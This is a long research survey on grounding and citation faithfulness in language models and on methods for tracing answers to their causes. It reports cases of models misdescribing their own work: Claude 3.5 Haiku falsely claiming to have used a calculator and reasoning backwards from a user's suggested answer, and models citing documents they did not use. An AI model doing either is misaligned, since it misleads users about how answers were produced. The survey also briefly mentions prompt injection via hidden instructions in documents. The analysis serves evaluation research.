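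*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept these prompts, replaced the judges and added three more benchmarks, for questions about images, questions answered from memory and questions answered with a search engine. The table shows the text-based scores for four of the 15 models.

| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
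| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro had far more factual knowledge than its predecessor but was worse at keeping to a document, so the two skills seem partly separate. All four models now have successors. In March 2026, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search with 85.6 percent and on memory with 78.9 percent, but he gave no score for grounding in documents.

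### How often the judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 answers, of which 252 were grounded and 68 were not. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report. The original benchmark used the first three judges, and the last two are the current ones.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers it accepted (of 68) | Grounded answers it rejected (of 252) |
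|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 69 |

The current judges miss fewer ungrounded answers but still make many mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about half of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 about a third. Most of the answers each judge rejected were grounded (42 of 75 for Gemini and 69 of 115 for GPT-5). A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the human raters 79 percent of the time, more often than either model, but it would have caught no ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers.

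These errors also distort the scores. On this test set, 79 percent of the answers were grounded, but the two judges' average score would be 70 percent. If their error rates were the same for every model, a real ten-point difference between two models would appear as less than four points. The published margins of about two points don't include this distortion.

The task is hard because a judge has to assess a whole answer, which fails if even one claim is unsupported. Judging separate claims is easier, and newer models may be better judges. But I wouldn't rely on a single automatic verdict to settle whether an answer is grounded.

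### Citations in search and research agents

Search products and "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a report, cite sources for the reader to check. A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim.

Search makes both failures less common. *MagTrace* (2026) tested systems on the magnetic order of materials and scored whether the papers they cited existed, were eligible and supported the claim. A system answering from memory scored 0.425, one that ran a single search scored 0.812, and a full research agent scored 0.867. Checking only that a cited paper exists would miss cases where its abstract contradicts the claim. Among citations to real papers with abstracts, this happened in 17 percent of those made from memory, 5 percent of those made after one search and 7 percent of those made by the agent.

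In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, almost all the papers that models cited were real. Of 4,649 real citations by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, 37.4 percent fully supported the claim, 46.7 percent partly supported it, and 15.9 percent led to the wrong paper. With Claude Opus as a second judge, the share of wrong papers was 10.6 percent.

Other studies give very different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that between 40 and 80 percent of citations were accurate, and that Perplexity's research agent listed sources that failed to support 97.5 percent of its relevant statements. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two more benchmarks. On one, citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. On the other, which used tasks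 from real Perplexity users, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

Some of this variation comes from the systems and subjects, but the scoring rules matter too. *ResearchQA* (2026) at first accepted a correct refusal only if the model cited passages from a prepared list. When the benchmark began accepting any passage that was really in the paper, the same models' scores for refusals rose by about 65 points. It also requires models to quote the paper word for word, because matching quotations by similarity of meaning would let an invented quotation on the right topic pass.

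Research agents also make it less clear which document a claim has to follow from. One agent may read a web page and write notes, and another may write the report from those notes. A sentence in the report can be faithful to the notes even if the notes misreport the page, so anyone checking whether the report is grounded should go back to the original pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors to the agent that introduced them. In two of the three systems it studied, unsupported content was the main problem early on, and wrong citations became more common later. In the third, unsupported content was the main problem throughout.

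### Two faithful citations that can't both be right

FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself, which is roughly true of Wikipedia biographies. Search results contradict each other more often. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out. The model answers that it premiered on 4 April 2017, citing one page, and that it was released on 30 May 2017, citing another. Each page gives the date the model attributes to it.

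Both sentences are grounded, so the answer scores 100 percent. But if "premiered" and "released" refer to the same event, as a reader would assume, no state of the world makes both sentences true. The answer therefore passes the grounding rule without being coherent, even though grounding is supposedly the stricter requirement.

This can happen because each sentence has its own supporting passage, and nothing requires the passages to agree. A checker can't fix this by testing whether each claim follows from all the documents combined. The documents contradict each other, so together they entail every claim, including that season 5 came out in 1950.

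Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions likely to produce conflicting search results and had experts label the results. For 182 questions, the results were incompatible. The experts attributed 115 of these conflicts to differences of opinion or research findings, 62 to outdated information and only five, including one about *Prison Break*, to misinformation. For another 115 questions, the results gave different answers that could all be true, as when one page names the largest airport by area and another names the busiest by passengers.

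With an ordinary prompt, between 90 and 98 percent of the models' factual sentences were grounded, but only 59 to 68 percent of their answers handled the disagreement appropriately. An appropriate answer ignores a page that is wrong, prefers recent figures to old ones and describes a real debate neutrally. When the prompt told the models what kind of conflict they faced, 88 to 91 percent of answers were appropriate, and grounding changed little. The models had trouble identifying the kind of conflict themselves, and the best of them did so correctly 65.3 percent of the time.

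A system can also cite conflicting sources without contradicting itself if it attributes each claim to its source. "One page gives 4 April and another gives 30 May" is grounded and coherent, but the user still has to find the correct date. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends that research agents show contradictions between their sources.

The opposite case, a coherent answer with no source, is much easier to find. PerplexityAI wrote that the actress Julia Faye's notable films included *Cleopatra* (1934). Her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film, and the film's page didn't mention her, so Min and colleagues counted the claim as an error. A world in which she appeared in the film is coherent, and the omissions from Wikipedia don't show that she didn't. Her absence from a complete cast list would be good evidence against the claim, but few documents are complete in this way.

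### The smallest hypothesis that would support a claim

Grounding treats a claim that needs one obvious extra assumption the same as a complete invention. Galitsky and Rybalov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, try to separate the two by measuring how much a checker would have to add to the source before it entailed the claim. Their score for a claim c and a source S is

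IG*(c, S) = IG(c, S) + λL(H).

H is the smallest hypothesis that entails c when added to S, L(H) is its length in bits, and λ sets the weight given to that length. IG (information gain) measures how far the answer moves a judge's probabilities from those the source supports. A high total suggests a hallucination.

The paper illustrates the first term with an answer from YandexGPT about the poet Alexander Pushkin's grandmothers. The model named one as Maria Alekseyevna Ganibalkova, who never existed, though the name looks like a garbled version of his real maternal grandmother's. If the source gives this name a probability of 1 in 8,192 and the answer gives it a probability of 1, the information gain is log₂ 8,192, or 13 bits.

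The second term puts grounding and the requirement on a single scale. If the source entails a claim, H is empty and the term is zero. If the claim contradicts the source, no consistent hypothesis will work and the term has no finite value. Grounding requires the term to be zero, while the requirement, with the source as background knowledge, only requires it to be finite. A checker could set a limit in between. Suppose the station's page had said that late trains use the main platform. The claim about platform 4 would then need only the assumption that platform 4 is the main one, whereas the claim about the buffet car would need an assumption about as long as the claim itself.

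I find this idea more convincing than the way Galitsky and Rybalov carry it out. They ask a language model for the missing assumption, then check that it fits the evidence and look for outside support. But language models can usually produce an assumption that makes a wrong answer follow, as the tests of IBE-Eval showed, so the method depends almost entirely on the penalty given to each assumption. They suggest estimating the penalty from the number of web pages that mention a hypothesis, with lower penalties for more common hypotheses. Popular myths would then get low penalties. Their main example of a bad explanation is that walking in cold water causes gout attacks by making uric acid crystallise, which they call a "widely circulating misconception".

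To catch such explanations, their system also generates rivals and rejects the original if a rival does better. They tested it on four datasets that they made by adding false details to existing ones. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were hallucinations with the share of hallucinations the system flagged. The average F1 was 0.71 for information gain alone, 0.80 with abduction and 0.86 with rival explanations.

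The results were weaker on a separate set of mathematics problems. For claims, the full system had an F1 of 76.6 out of 100, while two methods that ask a language model to judge scored 81.2 and 82.0. For explanations, it scored higher than both, with 79.3 against 73.2 and 77.0. For correct answers with misleading explanations, the errors it was designed to find, it scored 52.4, and an older method in which a model writes and answers its own checking questions scored 52.6. Galitsky and Rybalov warn that they adapted some of the other methods from different tasks, so these comparisons are tentative.

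The method could still help with the partly supported citations that were so common in *OpenBioRQ*. Telling readers exactly what a paper leaves out would help them more than labeling the citation "partial".

### Adding a joint coherence check

A checker could require every claim to be grounded and the whole answer to be coherent. This would catch the two *Prison Break* dates, as well as a research report that takes two different sample sizes for the same study from two sources. *TVIR* (2026), a benchmark for reports that combine text and images, includes a check of this kind, which looks for statements that "cannot all be true at the same time", unless the report explains the difference, such as by saying that the figures come from different years.

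The amount of extra work depends on how the checker looks for conflicts. The biographies in the FActScore study averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system. Grounding needs one judgement per fact, but comparing every pair takes 325 to 820 judgements. Pairwise checks also raise false alarms and miss conflicts that arise only among three or more claims.

A checker can skip pairs of claims that rest on the same passage, provided the passage is coherent and really entails them. But if 40 claims are divided equally among four documents, 600 of the 780 pairs still involve two documents. Comparing only claims about the same person, event or quantity would leave far fewer pairs, but the checker would have to recognise when differently worded claims are about the same thing and when similar claims are not. Cattan and colleagues found that search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 as answers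 to "When did Toyota first come?" The full articles showed that these were dates of different events, such as the founding of different divisions.

The combined check would still miss an answer that follows one wrong source or gives one side of a debate, because such an answer can be both fully grounded and coherent. With an ordinary prompt, the best model in the same study handled conflicting opinions appropriately only 36.2 percent of the time, and it often failed by presenting a single view. To catch such answers, the checker would have to read the sources they left out.

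When the check finds a conflict, someone has to decide which source to believe. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. Sometimes the documents contain the answer. One of the *Prison Break* pages lists the season's premiere as 4 April and its last episode as 30 May. The simplest explanation for both pages is that the season began in April and the other page's writer mistook the date of the last episode for the release date.

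## Tracing outputs to their causes

A citation can pass a grounding check even if the cited page had no effect on the answer. Suppose a chatbot learned in training that the last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10. It writes that time, and only then looks through its search results for a page that agrees and cites it.

Researchers call a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to make the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that fits.

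A reader who only wants to know when the train leaves might not care whether the model copied the time from the page or recalled it from memory. If the model's memory and the page are independent, their agreement is better evidence than a copied answer. But the agreement is much weaker evidence if the model picked the page because it agreed and passed over others that gave 22:50. An answer from memory also won't change when the timetable does.

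### How often citations are unfaithful

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to answer from documents and cite them. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, pasted it into a passage that didn't support the answer, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when it was a random passage, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

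These figures need a control, because a model might cite the passage even without the pasted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited his biography. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

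When Khan and Bhuyan pasted words into passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. When they used passages the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited the doctored passage somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. This higher rate doesn't show that the pasted words attracted citations, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the model cited every time without them.

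They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse.

Pasting words tests how a model chooses its citations, not where its answer came from. The model may well have used Ledger's biography and then cited the cartoon. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where the answer came from by replacing a date or other number with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asking again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had used its memory.

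Memory accounted for between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the classifiable claims. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. The four largest of the six models put citations on 89 to 100 percent of their claims from memory, about as often as on claims from the passages. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the false number and the one from memory and flagged the source as apparently wrong, a response the test had not allowed for.

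Abbas and colleagues then tried an automatic checker that tests whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at separating the two kinds of claim, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55. They argue that no such checker could succeed, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is right for ordinary documents, but their experiment doesn't show it. They had removed the original number from every passage, so a good checker should have detected that the cited passage gave a different number. The result mostly shows that this checker fails to detect changed numbers.

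### Removing passages from the prompt

Context attribution looks for the parts of a prompt that led to an answer. The best-known method is the one that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ContextCite*. It needs the prompt, the answer, and access to the probabilities the model gives to words. It works as follows:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sources, usually sentences.
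2. Make several versions of the prompt, each with a random half or so of the sources missing.
3. For each version, compute the probability p that the model would give the original answer, and convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present.

Each source's score is its weight in the linear model. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

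A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one source at a time and measures how the output changes. It is unreliable when sources repeat one another. In an invented example, a prompt contains a station's web page and a forum post that both give 23:10, and a page about ticket prices that has no effect.

| Timetable sources in the prompt | Probability of "23:10" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Station page and forum post | 0.90 | 2.20 |
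| Only one of them | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Neither | 0.20 | −1.39 |

Leave-one-out gives the station page and the forum post a score of 0.20 each, because either one still supports the answer when the other is removed. Removing both would probably have changed the answer, but these scores suggest that neither source mattered much. ContextCite also tries prompts with both missing. Removing the station page lowers the log-odds by 0.20 if the forum post is present and by 3.38 if it isn't. If all combinations are equally common, the linear model gives each source the average, 1.79, before LASSO shrinks it. This score reflects each source's influence better, but a linear model still can't represent the fact that either source alone would be enough.

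On two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 versions did at least as well as leave-one-out and several other methods at finding sources whose removal made the answer less probable. When an attacker had hidden instructions to the model in a document, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

Later methods mostly reduce the computation needed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits one predictor that works for new prompts, using the weights a model gives to earlier words as it generates text. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, partly by substituting a smaller model for the original, though smaller substitutes match the original model's scores less closely. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities these methods need, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*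 (2026) points out, so outsiders often can't apply the methods to the most widely used models.

Removing documents can also suggest that an answer depended on very different documents from the ones the model cited. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two right documents. Removing one of those two had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. Because a change in the citations alone counted as an effect, the seven documents may have influenced the answer less than their number suggests.

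### Why this answer rather than that one

Removing a passage shows what a model would have output without it, whereas replacing a fact in the passage shows what the model would have output given a different fact. Suppose a chatbot has memorized that the last train leaves at 23:10, and the station page it is given also lists that time. Removing the page lowers the probability of "23:10" only from 0.95 to 0.90, but changing the time on the page to 22:50 lowers it to 0.15. The page barely explains why the chatbot answered 23:10 rather than what it would have answered without the page, but it largely explains why the chatbot answered 23:10 rather than 22:50.

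Neither result is the true influence of the page, because each measures something different. Abbas and colleagues encountered this problem when they varied how far they shifted the dates. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 8.5 percent of cases when the dates moved by 2 to 5 years, and in 17.6 percent when they moved by 120 to 200 years. Whether the model "used the passage" therefore depended partly on how believable the altered date was.

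They also ran ContextCite on their 7-billion-parameter model to test whether its scores could distinguish memory from context. The scores had an AUROC of 0.507, which is close to chance. They suggest this is because removing a passage takes support away from every possible answer at once, without forcing a choice between two of them.

The best of the ten methods measured how much the model's probabilities at the disputed number alone changed when it received the passages. These methods reached about 0.79 on average, but they mainly detected what the model already knew. The 7-billion-parameter model could have made 220 of the claims without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. None of the methods distinguished well between knowing an answer and using that knowledge.

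The removal test is more useful for checking whether an answer depends on a suggestion. If a user suggests an answer and a chatbot agrees, the agreement is evidence only if the chatbot would have given that answer anyway. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer by naming any information they had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked four more times. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in the four repeats.

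Nine of eleven frontier models disclosed influential suggestions in 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini disclosed them in 71 percent and GPT-5.5 in 55 percent, but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference, in 65 and 23 percent of cases respectively. Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on their own answers, with the last line corrected to match the removal test. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When the same model was trained to disclose the influence in its private reasoning instead, the balanced accuracy of its final answers was 0.50, or chance level.

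This test measures dependence, so it counts a suggestion as having no influence if the suggestion only strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway. A model can rely on one cause even when another would have produced the same words, like the witness who tells the truth while a gangster waits to force the same testimony.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

When an answer comes from memory, the next question is which training text it came from. The direct test is to retrain the model without a given document and see whether the answer changes, but doing this for every document is infeasible for a large model.

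Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The method comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the idea as giving one training example very slightly more weight and working out how the model's parameters, and then its predictions, would shift. In the usual form, the influence of a training example z on an output q is

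I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L measures how badly the model predicts a text, ∇L is the slope of L with respect to the parameters, and H is the curvature of the average loss over the training set. A negative value means more weight on z would make q more probable.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts the average of ten train delays, which is 5 minutes, and one of the delays was 14 minutes. With squared error as the loss, the method estimates that removing this delay would lower the prediction by (14 − 5) / 10, to 4.1 minutes. Recalculating the average gives 4.0. Language models have billions of parameters, so researchers also have to approximate H, and the errors are much harder to check.

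A high score can mislead even when the estimate is accurate. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training example may score highly because it and the output share a feature that merely correlates with the relevant one. A document about Leeds might score highly for the train answer because it is also written as a timetable. Earlier studies of large training sets hadn't checked that the top-scoring documents had the property they were supposed to explain.

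Text matching is much cheaper. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It takes a response and searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those made up of many or unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
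4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the conversation.

When a model writes a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle, a user can open a matching web page and judge whether to trust it. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence supporting it. In another of their examples, a model solves a competition problem and writes that the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 is 210. The same calculation appears in its training data. A user can't tell from the match whether the model copied the line or worked it out, and the model might have written the same line without that document.

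Matching also misses causes. OLMoTrace tends to lose the true source of longer code snippets when programmers rename the variables, according to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026). Merging can even highlight a passage that never occurs whole in the data, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements and found 86 percent of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and only about 1 percent in the decision itself. A user would learn little from those matches about where the decision came from.

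### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace an answer through the model's own computation. Anthropic researchers introduced them in 2025, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. The inputs are a model, one prompt and one token of the output:

1. Train a replacement for part of the model, made of millions of "features" that are mostly inactive on any given prompt. Many correspond to concepts a person can recognise, such as Texas.
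2. Run the prompt and add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the replacement and the original. Keep the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, fixed.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the parts that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20 percent.
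5. Group related features by hand and label them.

The result is a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it by changing features in that model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced that answer.

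Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. In a small 18-layer model, the replacement run on its own matched the original's most likely next token in only 50 percent of test cases. The graphs were better at predicting how one feature affects another, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off.

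Some failures come from the fixed attention patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on option B, but left out how the model identified 1945 as the right date. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, though an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the answer, this suppression can lead it to invent one. To find suppressed features, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up "Michael Batkin", which again explains one output by contrast with another.

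Later work has extended the method and automated parts of it. *ADAG* (2026) generates descriptions of the graphs for models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers unfaithful to the retrieved documents, and uses this difference to detect unfaithful answers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that handles images, but relies on human experts to produce the final explanation.

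### What causes add to the requirement

Tracing an output to its causes can expose a guess that would pass a coherence test. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to compute the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't do directly. It said it had used a calculator. A world in which it had used one is coherent, but the model had no calculator, and the graph of its computation showed no sign of a real calculation.

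In another version, the user suggested a final answer of 4. Because the next step was to multiply by 5, the model worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new answer. When asked for the square root of 0.64 instead, the model computed the square root of 64 and still gave the right answer, whatever the user suggested.

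In principle, an attribution graph could also detect the possible-world reporter by tracing its answer about the diamond back to a calculation of what people would conclude from the footage. But nobody has traced a system like that, and a method that succeeds on a quarter of hand-picked prompts would be a weak defence against one.

None of these methods shows that an answer is true. The chatbot that gave the wrong closing time for the ticket office may have copied it from the station's page, in which case the citation would be correct and faithful but the time would still be wrong. Conversely, a chatbot that guesses 23:10 is right if the train leaves then. A checker can use a causal account to decide how much to trust the process, but still needs evidence about the railway to confirm the answer.

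### Which causes a method can find

An attribution is an explanation chosen from a limited list, so even the best one on the list can be wrong. ContextCite can attribute a response only to text in the prompt, and OLMoTrace only to documents that share the response's exact words. A person can also choose a method because it gives the result they want. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises this risk for claims about whose data influenced a model.

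Some methods can indicate that a cause is missing. If every source gets a low ContextCite score, the answer may have come from memory, or the linear model may have fitted badly. Attribution graphs are more explicit because their error nodes roughly measure what the features leave out. In one representative graph, features supplied about 80 percent of the input to the important nodes and error nodes supplied the rest. This measure still understates what is missing because it doesn't cover how the attention patterns formed, which was most of the explanation for the multiple-choice question.

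Interventions help, but they test only mechanisms that someone has already proposed. Lindsey and colleagues say they had a clear guess about the cosine prompts before they began, so the experiment didn't show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar case. Interventions can also put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and that kind of altered state occurred in training.

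Researchers can estimate how often a method misses the true cause by planting known causes and checking how many it finds. The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of cause. ContextCite, for example, was far better at finding hidden instructions than at identifying whether a date came from the documents or from the model's memory.
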